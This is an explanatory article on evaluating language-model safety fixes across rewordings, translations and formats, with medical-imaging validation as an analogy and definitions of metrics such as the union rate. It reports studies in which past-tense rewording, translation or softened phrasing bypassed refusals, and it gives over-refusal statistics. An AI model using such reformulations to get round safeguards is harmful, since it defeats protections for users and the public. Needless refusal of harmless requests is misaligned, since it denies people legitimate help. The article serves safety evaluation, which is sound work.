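# Testing language-model safety fixes across rewording, language and format

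## What a safety fix is and how it is usually tested

A safety fix is any training or added component that developers use to reduce one specified unsafe behaviour in a language model. Most often that behaviour is answering harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or malware. The most common fix is refusal training, which means fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. A filter that screens incoming requests is also a safety fix, though it does not change the model itself.

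Researchers test a safety fix by sending the model a list of harmful requests and counting how many it answers. The list nearly always gives each request in a single wording, in English, as a plain instruction. A user may word the same request differently, write it in Swahili or ask for the answer as a table, and the fix may not work in those cases.

### How refusals get into a model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, and nothing in its training objective favours declining a request.

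In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on prompts paired with finished answers until it produces similar answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers derive a reward from people's comparisons of answers and train the model to make high-reward answers more likely. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). RLHF normally needs a separate reward model to score the answers, and a badly trained one can spoil the result, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025). Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward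 model.

Refusals can appear in both stages, as the target answer to a harmful prompt in SFT and as the better answer of the pair in preference training. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that most refusals in one public safety dataset consist of a stock sentence of apology followed by an explanation of why the request is harmful.

Safety examples are a small part of what the model is trained on. For the 7-billion-parameter "thinking" version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, three safety collections supplied about 90,000 of the 2.27 million SFT prompts, or 4%. For the version that answers directly, a table in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists about 110,000 safety examples for SFT and 27,000 safety pairs for DPO. Not all of these examples teach refusal. One of the three collections includes both harmful and harmless prompts, and both direct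 and adversarial requests, according to *WildGuard* (2024).

Later training can also change a model's safety score. The 32-billion-parameter thinking model scored 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 65.3 after direct preference optimization (DPO) and 68.8 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. When Ettinger and colleagues extended that last stage from 750 steps to 2,300, the score rose to 83.6. The score improved in this case, but the change shows that a fix measured after one stage needs to be measured again after the last.

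No dataset can include every way of asking for every harmful thing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) therefore point out, in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, that refusal training has to generalize from a few examples of each harmful behaviour to every version the dataset leaves out. The central question in this subject is how far that generalization reaches.

### Two error rates

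The unsafe compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even when the test involves no attack. Over-refusal is the opposite mistake, refusing a harmless request, and testers report it as the share of harmless requests refused. A judge decides how each answer counts. The judge can be a person, a program or, most commonly now, another language model.

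In an invented example, a tester sends a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Before the fix, the model answers 38 of the harmful requests and refuses 3 of the harmless ones. After the fix, it answers 4 of the harmful requests and refuses 17 of the harmless ones.

- Unsafe compliance rate: 38/100 = 38% before, 4/100 = 4% after.
- Over-refusal: 3/100 = 3% before, 17/100 = 17% after.

The fix clearly had an effect, but whether it is worth having depends on who uses the model. If one request in a hundred is harmful, then among 10,000 requests the fix prevents about 34 unsafe answers and causes nearly 1,400 wrongful refusals. In practice there would be fewer wrongful refusals, because testers pick harmless requests that look suspicious. A model that refused everything would have a perfect unsafe compliance rate and be useless, so that rate means little without the wrongful refusal rate.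 The sample is also small. By binomial arithmetic, 4 unsafe answers in 100 requests are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.6% to 10%, and that range applies only to further requests of the same sort.

Real fixes show the same pattern. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) fine-tuned several small open models on a mixture of refusals, answers to harmless requests and general instruction data, then applied DPO. They tested the models on harmful requests in 60 languages. For each request, they made a harmless version by replacing the dangerous terms in a template with innocent ones.

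| Model | Unsafe compliance: before / after SFT / after SFT and DPO | Over-refusal: before / after SFT / after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% / 1.7% / 2.0% | 4.5% / 14.1% / 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% / 4.3% / 2.9% | 2.7% / 28.4% / 19.8% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% / 3.0% / 1.4% | 10.3% / 13.4% / 6.3% |

SFT sharply reduced unsafe answers but increased over-refusal in all three models. DPO then reversed most of that increase for Llama and about a third of it for Olmo, and it brought Apertus's over-refusal below its original level. The fix also lowered Llama's score on a school mathematics test from 84.0 to 68.5.

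The over-refusal figures are less reliable than the others. Human raters agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals counted as mistakes may have been reasonable. The figures also depend heavily on which harmless requests are used. On OR-Bench, a different public set, over-refusal in the same Llama model rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, while on the matched twins it ended almost where it began. Neuwinger and colleagues also report that about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts they examined were actually harmful.

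Two safety fixes can also look identical when tested only on harmful requests, yet differ considerably on harmless ones. Kim and Kim fine-tuned several versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The version trained on the usual refusals, which apologize and explain, complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one standard set and with only 39% of harmless requests that merely sound alarming, such as asking where to shoot a good photo. The version trained on refusals with the explanation but no apology also complied with 2% of the harmful requests, but with 71% of the harmless ones.

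Too many refusals in the training mix also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse a particular kind of rewording, its refusal rate on 100 borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6% when refusals made up 2% of the mix, and to 61% when they made up 30%.

### The ordinary test

Testers rarely write the harmful requests themselves. They usually take them from public sets, three of which are used very often. AdvBench (Zou and colleagues, 2023) is the oldest. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with an image, across areas such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. JBB-Behaviors, from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), is smaller, with 100 harmful requests in ten categories and 100 harmless requests on matching topics.

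Each harmful entry in such a set is called a seed request because researchers can write differently worded versions of it. The version in the benchmark is called the canonical form, and it is usually a direct request in English. The ordinary test uses only the canonical form.

The tester sends each request to the model and records the reply, generally with sampling randomness switched off so that the same request always gets the same answer. HarmBench stops the reply at 512 tokens. A judge then labels the reply safe or unsafe. Mazeika and colleagues trained their own judge, a version of Llama 2, to count a reply as unsafe if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the resulting code would not run, because a model too weak to write working malware should not get credit for safety. The tester then divides the number of replies labeled unsafe by the number of requests.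 Judges make mistakes, and their error rates vary a good deal.

*Safety for Whom?* (September 2026) follows this practice. It uses two automatic judges to score its models on HarmBench and two other sets of harmful prompts, and measures over-refusal on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Some developers combine both kinds of result into one score. The safety score in *Tulu 3* (2024) averages how often the model correctly refused or complied across several benchmarks. Such an average can stay level while one kind of error falls and the other rises.

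Low rates on several of these sets are weaker evidence than they look, because the sets are not independent. HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours are modelled on AdvBench and a 2023 competition. Of the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors, 18 come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench and the same competition, and 55 are new.

Careful testers guard against the most obvious way of cheating, training on the test. HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for tuning and forbids developers to tune on the other 410 or on anything with the same meaning. The Olmo 3 team searched its post-training data for eight-word runs that also occurred in test items, and removed any example that matched at least half of an item's runs. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar precaution with the judge. The developers trained a small model by reinforcement learning with a safety classifier in the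 loop, then left that classifier out of the safety evaluation in case the model had learned only to score well with it.

These are good precautions, but every test prompt can be new to the model and still resemble the training prompts in style, length and language. The Qwen developers, for example, drew their training and test prompts from different parts of the same collection, WildJailbreak. Deleting matching text doesn't remove this kind of resemblance. The test then estimates how the model would do on more prompts of the kind it trained on, which is useful to know but narrower than how it would do on harmful requests in general.

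### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a system receives in use differ systematically from those its developers trained and tested it on. Performance measured on the old inputs may not carry over to the new ones. This is an old problem throughout machine learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* closed with the open question of how models trained by its method would generalize outside their training distribution. For safety fixes, it helps to separate three kinds of shift, because a fix can work under one and fail under another.

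The most familiar shift from the training data is a new harmful topic. For example, developers train a model to refuse requests about weapons and fraud, and a user then asks, in the same direct English, for help harassing a neighbour. HarmBench does not allow developers to tune on its test behaviours, so a result obtained under that rule already covers a modest shift of this kind.

Other tests use inputs found by an adversary who works on the model until it complies, often with software that tries thousands of variations and keeps what helps. The result depends as much on the search as on the model. Chao and colleagues ran four attacks on Llama-2-7B and found unsafe compliance rates of 0%, 0%, 3% and 90%. The model's caution also led it to refuse more than 60% of their harmless requests. Training against one attack helps less against others. Mazeika and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter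 model to resist a particular automated attack, which then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the safety-trained Llama 2 model of the same size. The improvement was smaller against attacks that worked differently.

New forms of the same request fall between these. A form shift changes the wording, tense, language or format but keeps the intent. The model already refuses the topic, and asking in another way requires no skill or software. Ordinary users routinely make such shifts without meaning to. The boundary with adversarial search is not sharp, since a person who tries twenty rewordings and keeps the one that works has begun to search. Still, testing across rewording, language and format mainly means choosing a set of forms in advance, sending every request in every form and reporting plain rates.

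A low unsafe compliance rate on the canonical form of a set of requests may not hold for the same requests in other forms. In tests by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, gave unsafe answers to 1% of the JBB requests in canonical form and to 88% when given up to twenty past-tense rewordings of each. Neuwinger and colleagues tested newer models and found that Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to none of HarmBench's 200 standard requests in the original English but to 13.7% of the translated versions. The rate for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. The translated versions also substitute other specific terms, so language may not account for all of these changes.

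## External validation in medicine and its language-model counterpart

Medical researchers face the same problem with models that detect or predict disease, which may do well on patients like those they learned from and worse on everyone else. Researchers therefore distinguish internal from external validation. Internal validation uses patients from the population that supplied the development data, such as a fifth of the original patients set aside before training. External validation uses new patients, usually from another place or a later period. As Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) explain in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, internal validation checks for overfitting, where a model learns accidents of its particular training examples. External validation checks whether performance carries over to new settings.

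In these terms the ordinary safety test is an internal validation, since its requests usually resemble the training requests in form.

Many medical models are only validated internally. *Risk prediction models for hepatic encephalopathy following TIPS* reviews models that predict a brain disorder after a liver procedure. Twelve of its studies reported only internal validation, and four reported any external validation. The count also depends on what qualifies as external validation. In *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models for outcomes*, a review of models for a complication of dialysis, the share with external validation is 14% under a strict definition and 43% under a looser one. Readers who see a model described as "externally validated" therefore still need to check what the researchers changed.

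### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a neural network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays would work at hospitals outside its training data. They collected 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

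Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
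| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those sources, but only 0.815 in Indiana. The 0.931 is also far above the same network's score at either hospital alone, because pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. AUC measures how often the network ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without, across all possible pairs. By a rough calculation from those percentages, about three-quarters of the pairs in the pooled test set combine a Mount Sinai case with an NIH non-case, and a network can rank such a pair correctly just by recognizing the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ranked each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the image, they got an AUC of 0.861.

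A separate network, trained only to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. Removing the marker would not have solved the problem, because most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

A network can recognize the hospital without relying on it to detect pneumonia. An experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence that the pneumonia network did rely on it. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5% pneumonia at each hospital, the trained network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the disease was tied more closely to the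 hospital, with 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Performance did not always fall at a new hospital, and the drop was statistically clear in only three of five comparisons. The network trained on both sources had the highest Indiana score of the three, so it may still have been the best one available, although its test score overestimated how well it would perform there. Similarly, a safety fix can help in every wording, language and format and still be much less effective than its test score suggests.

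### COVID-19 and a shortcut that travels

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Many early networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays were trained on positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any difference between the collections also separated the infected from the uninfected. DeGrave and colleagues trained some networks on data of this kind and others on X-rays from a single Spanish region, then tested each on the other's data. On new X-rays from the training sources, the networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995. On the outside data, these fell to 0.76 and 0.70, a loss of about half or more of their margin over guessing.

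To find the cause, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This changed the network's output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. They also checked other explanations. Simpler networks lost just as much performance, and the gap remained when the researchers counted an outside X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so it is unlikely that the outside cases were simply harder to see.

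A shortcut that works at the training hospital may also work at a new one, so external testing can miss it. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at hospitals not represented in their training data. If men test positive more often than women at both hospitals, a network that relies on sex will appear to detect disease at both, which makes a good external score harder to interpret than a poor one.

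### The argument for form shifts

The same reasoning gives a case for testing safety fixes on reworded, translated and reformatted requests. It has three premises:

1. A fix may rely on a cue that accompanies harmful requests in its training data, such as an alarming word or a blunt English command, instead of on what the request is for.
2. A test drawn from the same source keeps the cue, so a fix that relies on the cue scores as well as a fix that responds to intent.
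3. A test that keeps the intent and removes the cue separates the two explanations, because only the fix that relied on the cue should get worse.

The parts correspond as follows.

| Medical imaging | Safety fix |
|---|---|
| Hospital | Form of the request |
| Diagnosis | Intent of the request |
| Scanner or technician's marking | Surface cue |
| New patients, same hospitals | New requests, canonical form |
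| New hospital | Held-out shift |
| Patients without the disease | Harmless requests |

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines content and spurious features in a way that applies to both columns. Let X be the input, Y the correct label and E the environment, which here means the hospital or the form of the prompt. A content feature C(X) must carry nearly all the information about Y that X does, and P(Y | C(X), E = e) must be the same for every environment e. A spurious feature Z(X) is one for which P(Y | Z(X), E = e) differs between at least two environments. For a safety fix, Y is whether the model should refuse, C(X) is the intent and Z(X) is the surface cue.

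There is good evidence that a fix can rely on a cue. *Safety Mirage* (2025) reports that a safety-fine-tuned version of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open model that takes images and text, refused about 90% of harmless queries after one innocuous word was added to them. The word was unrelated to harm, just as a metal marker is unrelated to pneumonia.

Spurious features are harder to separate from content in requests than in X-rays. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench repeat a small set of incriminating phrases, such as "without getting caught". Unlike a technician's marker, which is no evidence of pneumonia, such a phrase is real evidence of bad intent, and a sensible reader would use it too. A fix is flawed if it works only when the phrase is present. In practice, a fix may rely on both content and spurious features, to different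 degrees.

Balanced training data also make the premise less likely to hold. Zech and colleagues saw almost no gap when pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals. Refusal training can do the equivalent by including harmless requests that contain the alarming words, as some publicly available safety datasets do.

Whether the ordinary test keeps the cue depends on where its prompts come from. The Qwen3Guard developers drew training and test prompts from one collection, so the two clearly overlap. *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection* warns of the same problem in medicine: a test split has a "similar origin, structure, and bias" to the training data. The public benchmarks are also repetitive. Golchin and Wetter compared the 520 requests in AdvBench with one another and found that, at a moderate similarity threshold, only about 11% had no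 near-duplicate, compared with 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with duplicates for 16% of its requests. These figures describe only the tests, so for a model whose refusal data are secret, it remains an assumption that the same phrases are common in its training set.

Medical researchers have similarly inferred from a drop in a model's score that it relied on a cue. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then chose test patients so that those with and without fractures were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, and the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the patients on hospital variables such as the scanner, it fell to 0.52, which is no better than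 guessing. The fractures were still on the X-rays, so the drop pointed to reliance on the differences that matching had removed. A similar test on another group's fracture network, with fewer variables to match on, left its AUC at 0.99, so the method can also provide evidence that a model does not rely on the matched variables.

Golchin and Wetter reworded requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to remove the alarming language and sent them to ten language models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On AdvBench, the average unsafe compliance rate was 3.86% before the rewording and 87.54% after it. On HarmBench, it was 10.55% before and 79.10% after. These increases strongly suggest that refusals depended heavily on wording. They are weaker evidence about which cue triggered the refusals, because the rewriting changed more than isolated words and some of the new requests may not ask for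 quite the same thing.

That doubt suggests three conditions for the comparison to work. The request has to keep its intent in the new form, and someone has to check that it does, much as DeGrave and colleagues checked their labels. The model also has to understand the new form. A model that reads Swahili badly may give a confused answer, which a judge may count as safe. Finally, testers need harmless requests in the new form, to catch a model that refuses everything in Swahili. DeGrave and Janizek similarly advise, in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases.

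Zech and colleagues could not X-ray the same patient at all three hospital systems, so differences between patients were mixed up with differences between hospitals. A language-model tester can put the same seed request into every form and compare the answers directly. This is more like swapping the markers on an X-ray than testing at a new hospital, and it shows more clearly whether the change in form caused a change in the answer.

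### No list of sites, and users who choose

One objection is that hospitals exist before anyone decides to test at them, so a researcher could in principle draw a random sample of them, but nobody can randomly sample all the ways to word a request. If a fix holds in nine forms out of ten, that doesn't show it would hold in about 90% of all forms, because the tester made up the ten.

This objection is right about averages, which is a reason to report each form separately. It weakens the argument itself less, because a single form that keeps the intent and breaks the refusal is enough to show that the fix depended on something other than the intent. A list of hospitals also depends on what counts as a site. Zech and colleagues found that a network could separate Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients with 100% accuracy, partly because the two departments used different makes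 of scanner. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Mount Sinai could therefore count as one site or two, depending on the question, and testers of safety fixes have to make the same kind of choice when they select shifts. They have something close to a ready-made list for languages, but nothing like one for rewordings.

A more serious objection is that users can choose the form of a request. Patients don't choose a hospital to make a neural network fail, but a user who has been refused can ask again in another form. Suppose a fix fails on 2% of requests in each of ten forms, so that the average failure rate over forms is 2%. Someone who tries all ten forms gets unsafe answers to 2% of requests if the same ones fail in every form, but to 20% if different ones fail in each.

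Machine learning partly addresses this problem with worst-group risk, which Liu and colleagues describe as the highest error rate across groups in the data. If we treat each form as a group, worst-group risk measures the danger from a user who always uses the form that most often gets unsafe answers. It is still 2% in the example, so it doesn't capture the danger from a user who switches forms between requests. The relevant figure for that user is the union rate, the share of seed requests that the model answers unsafely in at least one tested form.

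The objection changes which rate matters and makes the test more necessary. For someone who speaks only Swahili, the rate in Swahili matters. For a determined user, the rates from a fixed list of forms are a lower bound, since anyone can try a form that was not on the list.

### What one passed test supports

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever validated for good, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They call a single external study "only a snapshot". One of their examples is a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the AUC expected in a new group ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. They write that even good results at tens of sites would not guarantee a good result at the next one.

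If a safety fix passes a test in Swahili, the result applies only to the model version, requests, translation and judge used in that test. It doesn't show that the fix works in Yoruba, or in Swahili mixed with English as people actually type it. The choice of judge matters because even experts disagree about labels. When seven radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays, all seven agreed on only 52. The date of the test matters too. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, became steadily less accurate in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, and language models change faster than surgical practice. At the start of that period, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did.

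Passing a test on paraphrases calls for the same caution. If one language model wrote all the paraphrases, they probably share its habits of style, and testing on a hundred of them may be closer to validating at one new hospital than at a hundred. The paraphrases may also all keep the cue that the fix reacts to. A faithful translation of a request that names a weapon still names the weapon, so a fix that reacts to the names of weapons could pass in twenty languages and fail on an English rewording that leaves the name out.

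Van Calster and colleagues also question the rule at some journals that every new model must come with "an external validation", because it tempts researchers to report only the setting where the model did well. Developers testing language models face the same temptation. In the translated tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, unsafe compliance fell for Llama-3.3-70B and rose for Olmo-3.1-32B, so a single selected result could have supported either conclusion about translation. Developers who test in several languages should publish the rate for each one.

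## The same request in another form: definition and measurement

To test a fix across forms, researchers have to decide which prompts count as the same request and how to count failures when each request comes in several versions. Two teams that decide differently can report very different failure rates for the same model.

### When two prompts are the same request

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) defines strong structural safety generalization for a set of inputs that mean the same thing, such as one instruction in English, Welsh and Tamil. A model has it over that set if a safe answer to one input guarantees a safe answer to all the others.

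Their formal version uses a linking M, which pairs each prompt in one collection with exactly one prompt in another. M is structural if every pair x and y meets two conditions:

- **Same meaning.** Either the embeddings of x and y (numerical representations of their content) are close enough, or a clearly specified transformation that reasonably preserves meaning turns one into the other.
- **Same harmfulness.** I(x) = I(y), where I labels each prompt safe or unsafe.

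A model is M-link safe if a safe answer to either member of a pair always comes with a safe answer to the other.

M-link safety requires only consistency, which is not enough to make a model safe or useful. A model that answers every harmful request in every form meets the requirement, because it never gives a safe answer that would have to carry over. A model that refuses everything also meets it. M-link safety therefore has to be read together with the unsafe compliance rate in canonical form and the over-refusal rate. A single pair with one safe and one unsafe answer violates the definition, so in practice researchers measure how often pairs violate it.

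Deciding whether two requests mean the same thing is hard. One working test is whether a complete answer to one would also satisfy the person who sent the other, ignoring the answer's language and layout.

A faithful translation passes this test, and Broomfield and colleagues treat translation as a standard example. Real translations are not always faithful. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 370 harmful requests into Chinese, and their judge rated 93.8% of the translations as keeping the intent.

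A request is harder to classify once it has been softened into a historical or abstract question. For example, a request for instructions might become a question about how people used to do the same thing. The two are the same request for practical purposes if a full answer to the question would contain the same instructions, but not if a paragraph of history would fully answer it. Zhou and colleagues also turned their seeds into indirect or hypothetical questions, and the judge rated only 82.4% of these as keeping the intent. Some had become abstract questions that were no longer very harmful.

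Scoring each answer against the original request avoids counting harmless answers as failures. The judge was shown the original harmful behaviour with every answer and decided whether the answer gave usable help with it, so a general answer to a softened question counted as safe. However, this method can make the softened form look safer than it is, because some of its prompts no longer ask for anything dangerous.

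A rewrite that asks for a different product fails the working test, even when the topic and most of the words stay the same. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) includes an example, though it mainly studies a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, is refused and then asks for less. One experiment used requests for usable content, such as instructions, code or text to send, that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Jordan rewrote 265 of them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The six models, which included Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 263 of the 265 rewrites on all four attempts. Based on the original refusal rates, they would have answered about 29 on all four attempts if rewriting had made no difference.

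A model that refuses to write a working script but gives an explanation may be behaving exactly as its developers intended, because the explanation doesn't provide the script. Counting those rewrites as form shifts would make the models' refusals look almost worthless, and an embedding comparison could easily miss the difference between the two requests. The cause is somewhat uncertain because Jordan did not run a control that changed the wording and kept the product fixed. The boundary between requests for usable content and other requests is also unclear. When models from two companies labelled the sometimes-refused prompts this way, they agreed on only 75.9%.

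Finally, a version can keep the request's meaning but be impossible for the model to understand. Broomfield and colleagues put harmful instructions into Welsh and Tamil, both as plain text and as images of text, and sent them to six models released in 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A separate automatic evaluator judged from the answers that the models had understood 44.82% of the text instructions and 2.83% of the image ones. The harm scorer gave a zero both for a refusal and for a failure to decode the prompt, so a low unsafe rate on the images is almost no evidence of refusal. Protection that comes from poor comprehension may also disappear when a later model reads Welsh better.

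Testers should therefore report how many prompts the model understood alongside the unsafe rate. They can also calculate the unsafe rate on the understood prompts alone. That figure is informative for one model but a poor basis for comparing models, because each model is scored on its own set of prompts.

### Four ways to count

Suppose a tester has n seed requests and sends each one in forms 0, 1, …, k, where form 0 is the canonical form. Let U(i, f) equal 1 if the model answers seed i unsafely in form f, and 0 if it answers safely. Then:

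- **Per-form rate:** r(f) = (1/n) × Σᵢ U(i, f)
- **Worst-form rate:** W = the largest r(f) over all forms f
- **Union rate:** A = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over all f of U(i, f)
- **New exposure:** E = (1/n) × Σᵢ [1 − U(i, 0)] × max over f ≥ 1 of U(i, f)

The worst-form rate averages over seeds and then takes the largest result. The union rate looks for any failure within each seed and then averages. In this invented example, a tester sends ten seeds in three forms:

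| Seed | Canonical | Paraphrase | Translation | Unsafe in any form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | yes |
| 2 | unsafe | safe | safe | yes |
| 3 | safe | unsafe | unsafe | yes |
| 4 | safe | safe | unsafe | yes |
| 5 | safe | safe | unsafe | yes |
| 6 to 10 | safe | safe | safe | no |

- Per-form rates: 2/10 = 20% in canonical form, 2/10 = 20% for the paraphrase and 3/10 = 30% for the translation.
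- Worst-form rate: 30%.
- Union rate: seeds 1 to 5 each fail somewhere, so 5/10 = 50%.
- New exposure: seeds 3, 4 and 5 are safe in canonical form and unsafe elsewhere, so 3/10 = 30%.

Paraphrasing made seed 2 safe and seed 3 unsafe, so the canonical form and the paraphrase have the same rate, and a tester who compared only the rates would miss both changes. New exposure counts seed 3, and every seed it counts violates Broomfield and colleagues' definition.

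The union rate always equals the canonical rate plus new exposure (here 20% + 30% = 50%), because every seed that fails in any form either fails in canonical form or fails only in other forms. It can't be lower than the worst-form rate or higher than the sum of the per-form rates. It equals the worst-form rate when every seed that fails in any form also fails in the worst form.

### Equal forms and equal attempts

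Adding a form can add seeds to the union but never remove them. The same is true of repeated attempts in a single form if the model's answers vary. Union rates of 50% over three forms and 60% over twenty therefore don't show which fix is better.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantities behind the rates have to be comparable in principle, and each rate has to be a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken failing the first condition to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Published work on language models often makes a similar mistake by comparing a rate from one attempt with a rate from the best of many. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 88% for GPT-4o, for example, reflects up to twenty attempts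 at each request as well as the change of tense.

Judge errors also accumulate in a union. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of safe answers as unsafe, independently in each form. With five forms, a model that never gives an unsafe answer has an expected union rate of 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%. With twenty forms, it is 18.2%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a real case of this in attacks that sample many answers and keep the one a judge scores as most harmful. The study collected 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, many of them from such attacks. Human labellers considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 (about 22%) harmful.

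The simplest fair comparison uses the same forms and the same number of attempts for both models, or for one model before and after a fix. If one tester used three forms and another used five, they can compare results on the forms they share or average the union rate over all sets of forms of a given size. In the ten-seed example, the three possible pairs of forms have union rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, so two forms average 40%, or 80% of the full union. One form averages 23%, a little under half of the full union.

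### Five forms and five models

Zhou and colleagues carried out the most direct test of whether the canonical form is enough. They took 370 seeds from HarmBench and AdvBench: 100 on physical harm, 100 on cyber abuse, 100 on fraud and 70 on violent wrongdoing. Each seed had five forms:

- the original English request;
- a paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back again;
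- a Chinese machine translation;
- a mixed-language version, in which an English sentence has its noun phrases in Chinese;
- an indirect or hypothetical question, written by the language model DeepSeek-V3.

Zhou and colleagues prepared all the versions in advance, so every model received the same text. Some earlier studies asked the tested model to translate or rephrase a request before answering it, so their results depended on both its willingness to answer and its skill at translating or rephrasing. Zhou and colleagues used translation software where they could because safety-trained models often refuse to reword harmful requests, or distort them when they do.

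The tested models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and together they produced 9,250 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer had no models in the test, judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it contained usable harmful content.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect | Union | New exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
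| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

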